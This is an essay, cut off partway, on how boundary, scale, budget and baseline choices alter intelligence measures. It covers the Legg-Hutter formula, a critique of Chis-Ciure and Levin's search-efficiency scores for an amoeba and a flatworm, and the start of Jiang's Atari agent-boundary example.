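# How the choice of system boundary and scale changes measured intelligence

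## Measuring intelligence: the agent, its boundary and its scale

A measure of intelligence scores a system (a person, an animal, a computer program, or a group of any of these) by how well it handles problems. Psychologists have scored people this way since the early twentieth century, and they have seldom had to ask what was taking the test, because it was one person working alone with a pencil and a time limit. Other systems have no such convention. A biologist can score a single ant or the whole nest. An engineer can score a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, either by itself or together with the search engine and notes file it uses at work. The scorer has to decide what belongs to the system, and then how finely, for how long and in how many copies to observe it. Both decisions can change the score and the order in which two systems rank.

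### The agent and its environment

No definition of intelligence is generally agreed on. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six candidates, including IQ scores, reward maximisation and the ability to predict, and proposes an extended version of the last. But the definitions overlap considerably. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some 70 from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and found the same features recurring: intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with its surroundings, it involves success at some goal, and it includes adapting to different goals and surroundings. Their own definition combines these features: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

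The agent is the system whose intelligence the examiner wants to measure. The environment is everything outside the agent that it senses and acts on. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, model the two as taking turns sending signals. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well the agent is doing. The agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to what it does next.

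Legg and Hutter illustrate this setup with a coin game in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they formalize their definition. A player guesses whether two 50-cent coins will land with zero, one or two heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. Fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" wins an average of 50 cents a round. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

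### The Legg-Hutter formula

Skill at one game is weak evidence of general ability, so Legg and Hutter add up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, and the sum runs over the environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, which the two authors cap at 1. The weight w(μ) sets how much that environment counts, and Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

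Simpler environments get more weight. The measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. That length depends on the reference machine, the computer on which the program would run, so the scores also depend on it to some degree. Suppose a simple environment has weight 1/4 and a complex one 1/16. A generalist that earns 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one has a weighted total of 0.2125. A specialist that earns 0 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one has a total of 0.0625. On this reasoning, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which is superb at a single complicated game, below a crude learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

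They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They argue that an intelligent agent follows this maxim, so a test should on average reward agents that do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this step but supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance across many environments. Υ also can't be computed exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment, so a working test would have to sample environments.

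How much an examiner must decide before V(π, μ) has a value is relevant to boundary and scale, whereas these two problems mostly are not.

The formula takes the agent, π, as given, so the examiner must already have decided what in the world counts as the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The mathematics therefore doesn't determine which side should be scored. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, met the same difficulty with reward. Reward might seem to belong to the agent, since pain arises inside the body, but an agent with full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the measure meaningless. They concede that the most accurate scheme would have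 a goal system separate from both the agent and the environment, but they fold that system into the environment because this suffices for their purpose. The definition of intelligence therefore already includes a decision about the boundary, and every score depends on it.

A measurement of intelligence must also specify the interface, which is the list of actions the agent can take and observations it can receive. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) defines the interface as a pair of finite sets and defines environments only with respect to such a pair, so changing the sets changes the environments. The interface may look obvious for a program, but it does not for a person. *Universal Intelligence* allows the agent to be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard, and questions whether humans would score very high, since much of the brain serves the human sense organs. A low score would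 apply to a human using a keyboard and would not settle how well the same person would do at the same puzzle with eyes and hands free.

The formula measures time in cycles of one perception and one action each, regardless of how long a cycle takes. An agent that takes a year to choose each move therefore gets the same score as one that makes the same moves immediately.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object to several of these presuppositions. They write that the definition assumes a given environment, a given goal, and an agent clearly distinct from its environment, with a boundary that implicitly determines what kinds of interaction can take place. They argue that the definition therefore misses a deeper sort of intelligence, the process by which agents and goals form. This larger claim is hard to test, and they do not offer a rival score, but their list of presuppositions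 holds even without that claim.

### Boundary, frame and baseline

The boundary determines whether each component (body, tool, memory, software, colleague) belongs to the agent or to the environment. It need not match the body's surface. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places a robot's motors and sensors, and an animal's muscles and skeleton, outside the agent because the agent cannot change them at will. An exercise in the chapter asks where to draw the line for driving, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one location or the choice is free. A driver's actions could be what the feet and hands do to the pedals and wheel, the forces of the tyres on the road, the twitches of the driver's muscles, or the choice of where to go. The choice of boundary affects test scores, since a driver who navigates well but has slow feet would do well if the actions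 are destinations and badly if they are pedal movements.

Reinforcement learning has had trouble treating such questions in general terms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes part of this trouble to the field having a standard mathematical model of an environment but no comparable model of an agent.

One proposal, drawn from statistics, is to place a system's boundary at its Markov blanket, a set of interface variables which, once known, make the inside and outside of the system statistically independent. For example, suppose two strangers play chess by post and influence each other only through the moves written on their cards. The cards form a Markov blanket because someone who has read them all learns nothing more about one player by studying the other, provided the players have no other influences in common, such as the same chess books. Researchers disagree about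 whether Markov blankets pick out a single boundary in real systems, which is discussed further under the rules for choosing a boundary.

A measurement needs more than a boundary. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can measure a system's agency, meaning its capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, only relative to a reference frame. Their frame has four parts: a boundary, a way to tell whether the system causes its own actions, a principle for telling real goals from trivial ones, and a decision about which changes of behaviour count as adapting. The need for a principle about goals is the least obvious. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "its goal is 20 degrees", so an observer needs some further principle to dismiss that goal as meaningless.

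Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, leaving a formal proof to later work. They also leave open what follows for intelligence. Their argument extends fairly directly to intelligence scores, at least, because the Legg-Hutter formula has no value until someone fixes the agent, the interface and the goals. A frame for measuring intelligence is the full set of choices, namely boundary, scale, goal and baseline, that must be fixed before the measurement has a value. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that scores depend on it, because a score can depend on a choice for which there are excellent reasons.

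The baseline is the reference performance against which an agent's performance is compared, often that of random choice. In the coin game, a player who always says "one" wins half the time. That is one and a half times as often as a player who picks at random among none, one and two, who wins a third of the time, and twice as often as a player who always says "none", who wins a quarter of the time. The Legg-Hutter score has no baseline, so even an agent that acts at random gets some credit from environments that give reward whatever it does.

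### Three senses of scale

People use "scale" for at least three things that an examiner can change independently, and much confusion comes from not saying which one changed.

The level of description is the grain at which the examiner tells states apart, for example molecules, cells or whole bodies. Say a courier has to find a flat in a town with 50 streets and 5,000 doors. When she arrives, she has found one place out of 50 if the examiner counts streets, or one out of 5,000 if the examiner counts doors. Her walk is the same, but a score that compares her with blind chance is a hundred times higher when the examiner counts doors. Abel and colleagues connect frames with David Marr's older idea of levels, which distinguishes the hardware of a process such as vision from its algorithm and from the problem it solves. Marr's levels are kinds of explanation, and the grain can change within any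 one of them.

Budget is the time, computation, money or number of attempts that the agent is allowed. Solving a crossword in ten minutes and solving it over a weekend are different tests, and they may favour different people. *Universal Intelligence* gives a numerical example. One agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per cycle and keeps using it. Another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the steady agent has 90 and the explorer 36. After 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by 936 to 900, and these figures imply that the totals are equal at cycle 640. Legg and Hutter say that which agent is better depends on how one values early reward against late reward.

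The usual way to weigh rewards over time is a discount rate, which shrinks each reward according to how far off it lies. At a rate of 0.95 per cycle, an agent has little reason to look more than about 20 cycles ahead. But every rate gives a different measure, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition without a free parameter. They therefore capped the total reward in each environment at 1. With the total bounded, the sum needs no discount, and each environment's own schedule of rewards determines how much late success is worth. The measure's preference about time therefore depends on the choice of environments and their weights.

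Researchers disagree more about whether the budget should include computation. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, and the AI researcher Pei Wang also made working with insufficient resources part of his definition. Legg and Hutter consider such clauses either superfluous or wrong. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems at a human level, nobody would rank it above a human because its brain is smaller. This is a good argument against dividing every score by the resources used, but a weaker one for ignoring computation when a buyer chooses between two programs with equal scores, one of which needs a thousand times as much computation as the other. *Universal Intelligence* itself treats efficiency as a separate quantity worth pursuing.

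Group size is the number of individuals, or copies of one program, that the examiner scores together. Six friends on a pub quiz team usually answer more questions than any of them would alone. Dividing the team's score by six does not give any one friend's score, because the friends know many of the same answers.

### When the ranking turns round

A ranking reversal occurs when agent A scores above agent B in one frame and below it in another. The steady agent and the explorer already show one when only the budget changes. Changing the boundary can also cause a reversal, as in the following example, whose test and results are invented.

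| | Alone | With a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 80 |
| Ben | 50 | 90 |

Ann leads Ben by ten points when they work alone, but Ben leads by ten when each has a calculator. The calculator adds 20 points to Ann's score and 40 to Ben's, which reverses their order. "Ann is better at this test" is therefore true only when they work without calculators, and somebody who hears it without that condition learns very little.

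It remains open which score is the person's own. One argument for the left column is that anyone can buy a calculator, so its contribution should not be credited to any particular person. But the same device added different amounts to Ann's and Ben's scores, presumably because of some difference between them. The left column also includes outside help, since Ann may be using a pencil and a method for long division that she did not invent.

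We can't tell from the scores alone whether the calculator is part of the agent, because the same session fits two descriptions. Ben's 90 may be the score of a larger agent, Ben plus calculator, in an environment that contains only the test, or it may be the score of Ben alone in an environment that also contains a calculator. Both descriptions give 90 for this session, but they give different scores across the wide range of environments that the Legg-Hutter formula covers. An agent that includes the calculator has it in every environment, whereas Ben alone has it only in environments that supply one and has to do the sums himself in the rest.

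It is also unclear whether the two columns measure the same ability. Without calculators, the test may mostly measure quick and accurate arithmetic, while with them it may measure whether a person can tell which calculation a problem requires. If so, Ann is better at one skill and Ben at another, which is no more paradoxical than a sprinter losing to a marathon runner over the longer distance. A reversal alone therefore does not prove that intelligence is relative to the observer. Someone who holds that view must also show that both frames measure one ability, and someone who denies it needs a reason for calling one of the frames the right one.

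The real cases below test these questions harder than an invented one can, and they differ in which choice they vary. Some change the boundary. The boundary of a learning program can be drawn inside the software itself, and *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) points out that the best attainable values generally depend on where it is drawn. The man with a notebook and the language model inside its surrounding software raise the same problem as Ann and Ben, but taking the tool away is less simple. Other cases change the scale. The amoeba and the flatworm are described at different levels, and language models are given larger budgets or run as more copies. In the comparison of ants and people carrying the same load, boundary and scale change together, because enlarging the group also changes who the agent is.

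## An amoeba and a flatworm: search efficiency against chance

An amoeba moving towards a chemical and a flatworm regrowing its head are doing different tasks, and how long each takes means little unless we know how hard its task is. One way to compare them is to measure how much better each does at its own task than blind chance would. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) propose such a measure, called search efficiency, or K. They calculate a K of about 2 for the amoeba and about 21 for the flatworm. Each unit of K is a factor of ten, so by their figures the flatworm's advantage over chance is about 10¹⁹ times the amoeba's. Most of that gap depends on how they describe the flatworm's task.

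### Problem-solving in cells and tissues

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, has long argued that things other than brains can solve problems. *Bioelectric networks* compares living bodies to nested dolls. Networks of molecules make up the parts of cells, which make up cells, then tissues, organs, organisms and swarms, and each level solves its own problems. People overlook this because they are used to spotting intelligence in medium-sized objects that move at medium speeds. If we could taste our own blood chemistry, we might see our kidneys as intelligent too.

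On this view, a cell or tissue moves through a problem space much as an animal moves through a landscape, but the space may consist of chemical states, patterns of gene activity or body shapes. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* proposes that living things solved problems in metabolism first, and only later in the three-dimensional space where animals move. Intelligence here means reaching a fixed goal by variable means, a definition from the psychologist William James. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe certain structures in embryos that normally consist of many cells. When experimenters make the cells drastically larger, a single cell can bend its internal skeleton to form the same structure.

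Levin uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the scale of the goals that a system can reliably reach despite obstacles and damage to its own parts. (In physics, an event's light cone is the region of space and time that it can influence.) An amoeba's goals may extend over a fraction of a millimetre and some minutes. The cells of an injured flatworm rebuild a head over days or weeks, which none of them could do alone, so as a group they have a larger cone. Levin also thinks that the shared goal binds many cells into one agent, which makes the cone relevant to boundaries as well as to scale. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the evolution of life as a continuous expansion of these cones. Unlike K, which concerns how efficiently a system reaches its goals, the cone concerns how large those goals are.

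### The problem space and the formula

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon introduced problem spaces in 1972 to describe how people solve puzzles, as a search through possible positions by means of permitted moves. Chis-Ciure and Levin extend the idea to five components, P = ⟨S, O, C, E, H⟩, and fill them in for the amoeba as follows:

- **States (S)** are the configurations the system can be in. For the amoeba they divide the cell's surface into about 500 patches.
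- **Operators (O)** are the moves from one state to another, each with a cost. The amoeba pushes out a pseudopod, a temporary "foot" about 3 micrometres long, roughly every 15 seconds.
- **Constraints (C)** are the moves that physics rules out, such as a protrusion that would tear the membrane.
- **Evaluation (E)** ranks states by how good they are for the system. For the amoeba it is the energy spent per unit of distance.
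- **Horizon (H)** is the number of steps ahead that the system takes into account, which they put at about 1 for the amoeba.

K then compares two costs of reaching the goal:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_blind is the expected cost for a searcher that picks its moves at random, and τ_agent is the expected cost for the organism. An organism that does no better than chance has a K of 0. Each additional unit of K means a tenfold reduction in expected cost, so a K of 2 means a hundredfold reduction. The random searcher must face the same constraints and the same costs per move as the organism. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is only as reliable as this baseline, since an unfairly handicapped random searcher would make any organism look intelligent.

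### The amoeba's hundred micrometres

The amoeba is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a single cell about 10 micrometres across. It can move toward higher concentrations of the chemical cyclic AMP. In the calculation, it has to travel ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres, to reach a patch of food.

A random walker takes about L²/D to cover a distance L, where D describes how quickly the walker spreads out. Chis-Ciure and Levin take D to be 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, citing *Hypoxia triggers collective aerotactic migration in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Cochet-Escartin, Demircigil and colleagues, 2021). This makes L²/D 250 to 333 minutes, or about 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the real amoeba's time at about 100 seconds, which is 150 to 200 times faster than chance and gives a K of 2.18 to 2.30.

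Another standard formula for the random walk, L²/2D, halves the estimated time for a blind search and gives a K of 1.88 to 2.00. On a flat surface the divisor can be 4D, which lowers K to about 1.6. Both formulas, however, give the time to get 100 micrometres away in any direction, and a blind walker would usually take much longer to hit one small patch. On this point, the calculation probably doesn't overstate the advantage over chance and may even understate it.

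The 100 seconds are harder to accept, since they require a speed of 60 micrometres per minute. Amselem, Theves and colleagues (2012), in *A Stochastic Description of Dictyostelium Chemotaxis*, tracked large numbers of these amoebae in steady gradients of cyclic AMP. In one comparison, cells in the two halves of the chamber averaged 8.5 and 7.6 micrometres per minute. At 8 micrometres per minute, even a perfectly straight path takes over 12 minutes, which lowers K to about 1.4. The cells' progress up the gradient was only 25% to 36% of the distance they crawled, so the trip would take 36 to 47 minutes, giving a K of 0.8 to 0.9. Chis-Ciure and Levin's own description of the pseudopods also implies a slower trip, since a cell that advances 3 micrometres every 15 seconds needs about 500 seconds. The amoeba still beats chance on all of these figures, but by a factor of perhaps 6 to 35 rather than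 175.

The random baseline also includes some of the amoeba's own search skill. Without a signal, an amoeba tends to keep moving in the same direction, for about 9 minutes according to *The Roles of Signaling in Cytoskeletal Changes, Random Movement, Direction-Sensing and Polarization*, which describes this habit as a search strategy. Because D comes from tracking live cells, it already reflects this habit. The amoeba's K therefore measures only what following the chemical adds to that skill.

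Whether the amoeba is looking for food is also debatable. *Interplay of mesoscale physics and agent-like behaviors* explains that starving amoebae use cyclic AMP as a signal to gather into a multicellular body. But *Chemotactic network responses to live bacteria show independence of phagocytosis* reports that growing amoebae also follow cyclic AMP from the bacteria they eat. K has the same value in both cases because the distance is the same, although joining other amoebae and finding food are different goals.

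### The flatworm's new head

*Dugesia japonica* is a planarian, a freshwater flatworm that can regrow lost body parts. Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2019), whose experiment Chis-Ciure and Levin use, kept worms in barium chloride, which blocks the channels that let potassium pass through cell membranes. The heads of about 83% of the worms disintegrated within 72 hours. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. The tolerance, which was not a permanent genetic change, disappeared after 30 days in fresh water, and a second dose of barium then destroyed the head within a day.

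Emmons-Bell and colleagues also measured which genes were active in the new heads. About 2,700 transcripts (the RNA copies that cells make of genes) had changed, out of roughly 138,000. Chis-Ciure and Levin treat the worm's task as finding the right genes to change, and they calculate K in four steps:

1. Suppose that ten of the 2,700 genes have to change together. There are 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes out of 2,700.
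2. The worm has about 100,000 stem cells. If each tries one new combination per 30-hour division cycle, trying all of them takes 5.6 × 10²² cycles.
3. That comes to about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ years.
4. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds. The ratio is about 10²¹, so K is about 21.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Elsewhere it gives the time between stem-cell divisions as about 6 hours, which would lower K by 0.7, and it describes the worm's saving as roughly "ten-billion-fold", which is far less than 10²¹. These inconsistencies matter much less than the assumption in the first step.

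### How many genes have to change?

Chis-Ciure and Levin call their baseline very conservative, meaning that it makes the worm look less intelligent than it is. But none of the experiments they cite shows that the worm needs ten changes, and ten is the only number for which they calculate K. The other rows below are not theirs and come from repeating the same four steps with a different number of genes.

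| Genes that must change together | Combinations | Time for the blind search | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 × 10⁵⁰ | 6 × 10⁴² years | 44 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10⁹ | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10⁶ | 46 days | 0.1 |

If two genes are enough, the flatworm scores below the amoeba, whether the amoeba's score is 2.2 or only 0.8. Yet the worm does the same thing in every row. If a single gene were enough, the stem cells could try all 2,700 in their first cycle, and the worm's K would be about −1.5, which is worse than chance. This absurd result arises partly because the 37 days include the time the worm takes to build a head, whereas the blind searcher builds nothing. Sandmann, Vogg and colleagues (2011) note in *The head-regeneration transcriptome of the planarian Schmidtea mediterranea* that planarians can normally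 regrow a head in less than a week.

There is some reason to take the lower rows seriously, because Chis-Ciure and Levin report that drugs which block calcium or chloride channels prevent barium from destroying the head. If blocking one type of channel protects the worm, a few genetic changes might be enough too. This is only weak evidence, since many genes may encode the channels that one drug blocks, and protecting a head is easier than growing one. Still, it's hard to see why ten should count as a cautious estimate.

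The figure of 2,700 is uncertain as well. Many of those genes may have changed because the worm was stressed or growing a head, not because they help it tolerate barium. Levin's laboratory has since repeated the barium experiment, sequencing worms individually instead of pooling them (Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin, 2026, *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*). It also sequenced worms that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water, a control the 2019 study lacked. Only 132 genes differed between the barium-tolerant worms and intact ones, and 42 of these had also changed in the worms regrown without barium.

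Choosing ten genes out of 132 gives a K of about 8, and choosing ten out of the remaining 90 gives about 6.3. Choosing five out of 132 gives 2.0, about the same as for Chis-Ciure and Levin's amoeba. These values do not simply correct the old one, because the 2026 study sequenced whole worms and the 2019 study sequenced heads, so changes confined to the head would have been harder to detect in 2026. The statistical thresholds also differed. But the choice of tissue and controls should not be able to lower an animal's measured intelligence by 13 orders of magnitude.

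The new study also raises the question of whether the worms search at all. Ten of the 12 barium-tolerant worms had similar patterns of gene activity, and the other two formed a possible second group. Kapsetaki and colleagues conclude that the data do not fit the idea that the worms individually find many different solutions. This is consistent with Chis-Ciure and Levin's calculation, which assumes that working combinations are extremely rare. But worms would also resemble one another if they all had the same built-in response, and Kapsetaki and colleagues suggest that the response may be "intrinsically encoded". In that case, any search took place among the worm's ancestors, and the searching agent would be the lineage. The 37 days would only be the time a worm takes to carry out the response, which is the wrong figure to use in the formula. Nobody has yet watched a worm search through patterns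 of gene activity, because sequencing destroys the worm and so gives only one reading from each.

### Two kinds of blind search

The amoeba's baseline is blind wandering over a surface, where each step ends close to where it began. The flatworm's baseline is a blind search through a list of complete ten-gene combinations, where finding a nearly correct combination doesn't help to find the correct one. K is defined relative to a random walk, which fits the amoeba's baseline much better than the flatworm's.

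Suppose we gave the amoeba the same kind of baseline as the flatworm. The amoeba needs about 33 pseudopods of 3 micrometres each to cover 100 micrometres. If each pseudopod can point in one of four directions, there are 4³³, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, possible sequences. Compared with a blind searcher that tries whole sequences until it hits the right one, the amoeba would have a K of about 20, almost the same as the flatworm's. This assumes that only one sequence works, which is unreasonable because many paths lead to the food. But the flatworm calculation also assumes that only one gene combination works. If one combination in a million would do, the flatworm's K would drop from 21 to 15.

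We can also compare the flatworm with a random search that builds on small steps. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) shows that random variation finds a target far faster when it keeps each partial success than when it has to find the whole target at once. Suppose each of the ten gene changes helps a little on its own, and the cells can detect this and keep the change. With 100,000 cells and 2,700 genes, the worm can try every single-gene change in each cycle, so it needs at most ten cycles, or about 12 days. Even if its cells did nothing more sophisticated, the worm would have a K above 21 by Chis-Ciure and Levin's method. We don't know whether partial solutions to barium help in this way, but a K of 21 is clearly compatible with a very simple mechanism.

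The same is true of the amoeba. Bosgraaf and Van Haastert (2009), in *Navigation of Chemotactic Cells by Parallel Signaling to Pseudopod Persistence and Orientation*, found that a shallow gradient only slightly biases where the cell extends its pseudopods. The cell's tendency to keep going the same way then amplifies the effect of this bias up to fivefold. In *Memoryless chemotaxis with discrete cues*, a model cell with no memory and no complex processing searches optimally for the source of a chemical using local information alone. These findings count against treating a high K as evidence of anything like planning, but not against using K as a measure of results. The Legg-Hutter formula also ignores how an agent chooses its actions.

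### Seconds or work

K is defined in terms of energy use, in units such as joules or molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe it as the number of orders of magnitude of dissipated work that an organism saves, but both of their calculations use seconds. This may not matter for the amoeba, because if a cell burns energy at the same steady rate whether it wanders or steers, the ratio of the times equals the ratio of the energies.

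For the flatworm, it matters whether the search is measured in time or in work, because its stem cells search in parallel. Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that without the 100,000 cells the blind search would take 100,000 times as long, which adds 5 to K and brings it to about 26. At two genes, this would raise the flatworm from 0.1 to 5.1 and put it back above the amoeba. Measured in work, K would stay at about 21, because trying 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations takes the same number of cell divisions, and so roughly the same energy, whether one cell tries them all or many cells share them. Choosing how many cells the blind search may use means choosing a group size, a choice that arises again when ants and people move the same load.

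### Choosing the level of description

Chis-Ciure and Levin argue that K is scale-invariant because the blind searcher's cost and the organism's cost both grow with the size of the problem space. This holds only if the organism's cost does grow. A finer description of the same behaviour raises only the blind searcher's cost, so K rises. The courier's K, for example, rises by 2 points when the examiner counts doors instead of streets.

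They concede much of this in their conclusion, using the example of a small circuit in the brain's cortex with 10,000 neurons and a million synapses (the connections between neurons). The blind search could run through synapse strengths, firing rates or entire sequences of spikes (the neurons' electrical pulses). Each choice changes the number of states by orders of magnitude and shifts K by a constant. The rankings would stay the same if every system received the same constant, but the amoeba, the flatworm and the cortex each have their own description and therefore their own constant.

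The horizon H, which enters neither calculation of K, has a similar weakness. Chis-Ciure and Levin give the flatworm a horizon of about 22,000 steps and the amoeba a horizon of 1, which they interpret as a four-order-of-magnitude gain in predictive depth. The flatworm's figure is a 6-hour phase of the stem cell's division cycle, divided into steps of 1 second. The amoeba's is the third of a second that cyclic AMP takes to diffuse across the cell, divided into steps of 0.3 seconds. With steps of 6 hours, the flatworm's horizon would also be 1. If the amoeba's horizon were instead based on the 9 minutes for which it keeps its direction, it would be 1,800.

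They also say that K adds up over independent stages of a search, so one could work out how much each level of a body contributes. K does add up when the ratios multiply, as they do if a searcher has to find two things at once and can't tell when it has found only one. But it doesn't add up for tasks done one after the other. An amoeba that makes its trip twice takes 200 seconds, against 35,000 by chance, which is the same ratio as for one trip and so gives the same K.

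The paper responds to all such difficulties by arguing that K is valuable because it forces researchers to state these choices explicitly. This seems right. A reader can repeat the flatworm calculation with two genes only because the paper states that it used ten, and many claims about animal intelligence are harder to check. But disclosing a choice does not justify it, and a reader who sees only "K = 21" does not learn that the answer could have been 3 or 44.

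K is most reliable for comparing two agents on the same problem, described in the same way. The blind-search baseline then cancels when we subtract one K from the other, so the difference depends only on the ratio of the two agents' times, which we could measure with a stopwatch. The baseline affects the comparison only when the problems differ, and in that case the formula doesn't determine how to set it. Even the ratio of times depends on the test environment. *A Worldwide Competition to Compare the Speed and Chemotactic Accuracy* describes a maze race between *Dictyostelium* and human cells that resemble neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The two move at similar speeds on flat surfaces, but the human cells were much faster in the maze's narrow channels.

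*A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) proposes a measure that uses a baseline other than chance and is meant to cover everything from physical systems to humans and AI. It defines the difficulty of a goal relative to the ability of the system or of some benchmark. This avoids listing every possible state, but someone has to decide whose ability sets the standard. Chis-Ciure and Levin chose chance to avoid that sort of decision.

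### Is efficient search cognition?

Chis-Ciure and Levin designed K to help settle an older dispute about whether organisms without brains have cognition. Proponents see a continuum, and *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* denies any bright line between "truly cognitive" and "pseudo cognitive" systems. Chis-Ciure and Levin respond to several sceptics of this view.

According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, the philosopher Fred Adams (2018) holds that biologists stretch words such as "learning", "memory" and "decision" when they apply them to cells. For Adams, cognition requires representations, which are inner states that are about something, can be wrong, and present their object under a particular aspect, as when someone recognises the morning star without knowing that it is also the evening star. They answer him with another flatworm experiment, in which a drug altered the electrical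 pattern across the bodies of one-headed worms. The worms still looked normal, but when experimenters cut them, the pieces grew into worms with two heads, and did so again after later cuts. The pattern therefore determined the body the worm would grow if injured, rather than reflecting the body it had, and Chis-Ciure and Levin describe it as a memory of a target.

This is better evidence on Adams's question than any value of K, because it shows a stored state that differs from the present one and controls what happens later. It may not satisfy him, though, because a thermostat set to 25 degrees in a cold room also stores such a state, and few people would say it has a thought about warm rooms. The experiment shows something like memory, but it does not settle whether the worm represents two-headedness in the demanding sense Adams has in mind.

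Carrie Figdor (2022), also a philosopher, objects to the "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions". She argues that biologists identify a function partly by its evolutionary history and by the structures that carry it out, so they can't simply transfer it from one branch of life to another. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that measured constraints, costs and time limits tie each problem space to a real organism. This helps describe a single species but does less for comparisons between species, where the flatworm and the amoeba receive such different baselines. Chis-Ciure and Levin admit that their case against Figdor would amount to hand-waving without transparency about these choices.

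Loy and colleagues (2021) object to the evidence, since their review found that experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms have clear limitations and that some results have not replicated. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that such experiments are difficult, and cite other findings and K as grounds for optimism. But K does not show whether a cell can learn an association, because an organism can score well on it without learning anything.

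They also grant that K does not by itself amount to cognition in Adams's full sense, but they end by challenging readers to say what cognition is, if not what they have measured. Facchin, in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, gives a reason to decline the challenge. He argues that nobody can identify a mark of the cognitive at present, because research traditions in cognitive science use incompatible marks and there is no principled way to choose between them. Published replies to K itself are hard to find, and the wider question is still open in 2026, when *Integrating levels of explanation* lists the boundaries of cognition among the field's major challenges.

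A simpler objection to K comes from James's definition, which Chis-Ciure and Levin adopt. A marble released at the rim of a bowl reaches the bottom much faster than one pushed about at random, so it too has a positive K if reaching the bottom counts as its goal. Their framework requires that goals be inherent to the system, which presumably excludes the marble, but that requirement is part of the problem's description, not the formula. James's "variable means" would distinguish the marble from an intelligent system more directly, because a marble blocked by a ridge stays behind it, whereas an intelligent system should find another way round. The flatworms' K of 21 comes from one poison, so researchers could test for variable means by exposing the worms to several unfamiliar poisons, each requiring a different change in gene activity, and counting how many they overcome.

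## A learning program: which parts belong to the agent

The flatworm's score depended on how many genes it had to change, which nobody yet knows. With a game-playing program, an engineer can record every screen it received and every button it pressed, then score the same record with the boundary drawn in different places, so any change in the score must come from the boundary.

### From the game's memory to the button

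Nan Jiang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, does this in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. His example is a program that learns to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen. Several things happen between the game and the button press:

- The game's memory holds the position of every object, along with the state of the random number generator, the routine that produces the game's chance events.
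- The game draws a picture from this memory.
- A preparatory step shrinks the picture, which has a higher resolution than the program needs.
- A neural network, which is a stack of layers that each do simple calculations on the output of the layer before, estimates how good each button press would be. The program presses the best one.

The boundary can go between any two of these steps. For example, the agent observes small pictures if the shrinking belongs to the environment, but observes large pictures and discards some of the detail if the shrinking belongs to the agent. At the earliest boundary, which Jiang calls "boundary 0", the state of the random number generator is part of the situation the agent faces. Nothing then happens by chance after the game starts, and the program's inability to see the generator becomes a limitation of the agent. A very late boundary would leave even the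 network's early layers outside the agent.

The program does the same calculations wherever we draw the line. What changes are many of the quantities that theorists use to judge it.

### Which quantities change

The value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on. Jiang uses a small example to show how this value depends on the boundary. A player faces one of two situations, each half the time, and has only one button. Pressing it gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. If the agent can tell the two apart, their values are 1 and 0. If shrinking the picture makes them look identical, and the shrinking counts as part of the environment, there is only one situation, which gives 1 or 0 at random and has a value of 0.5.

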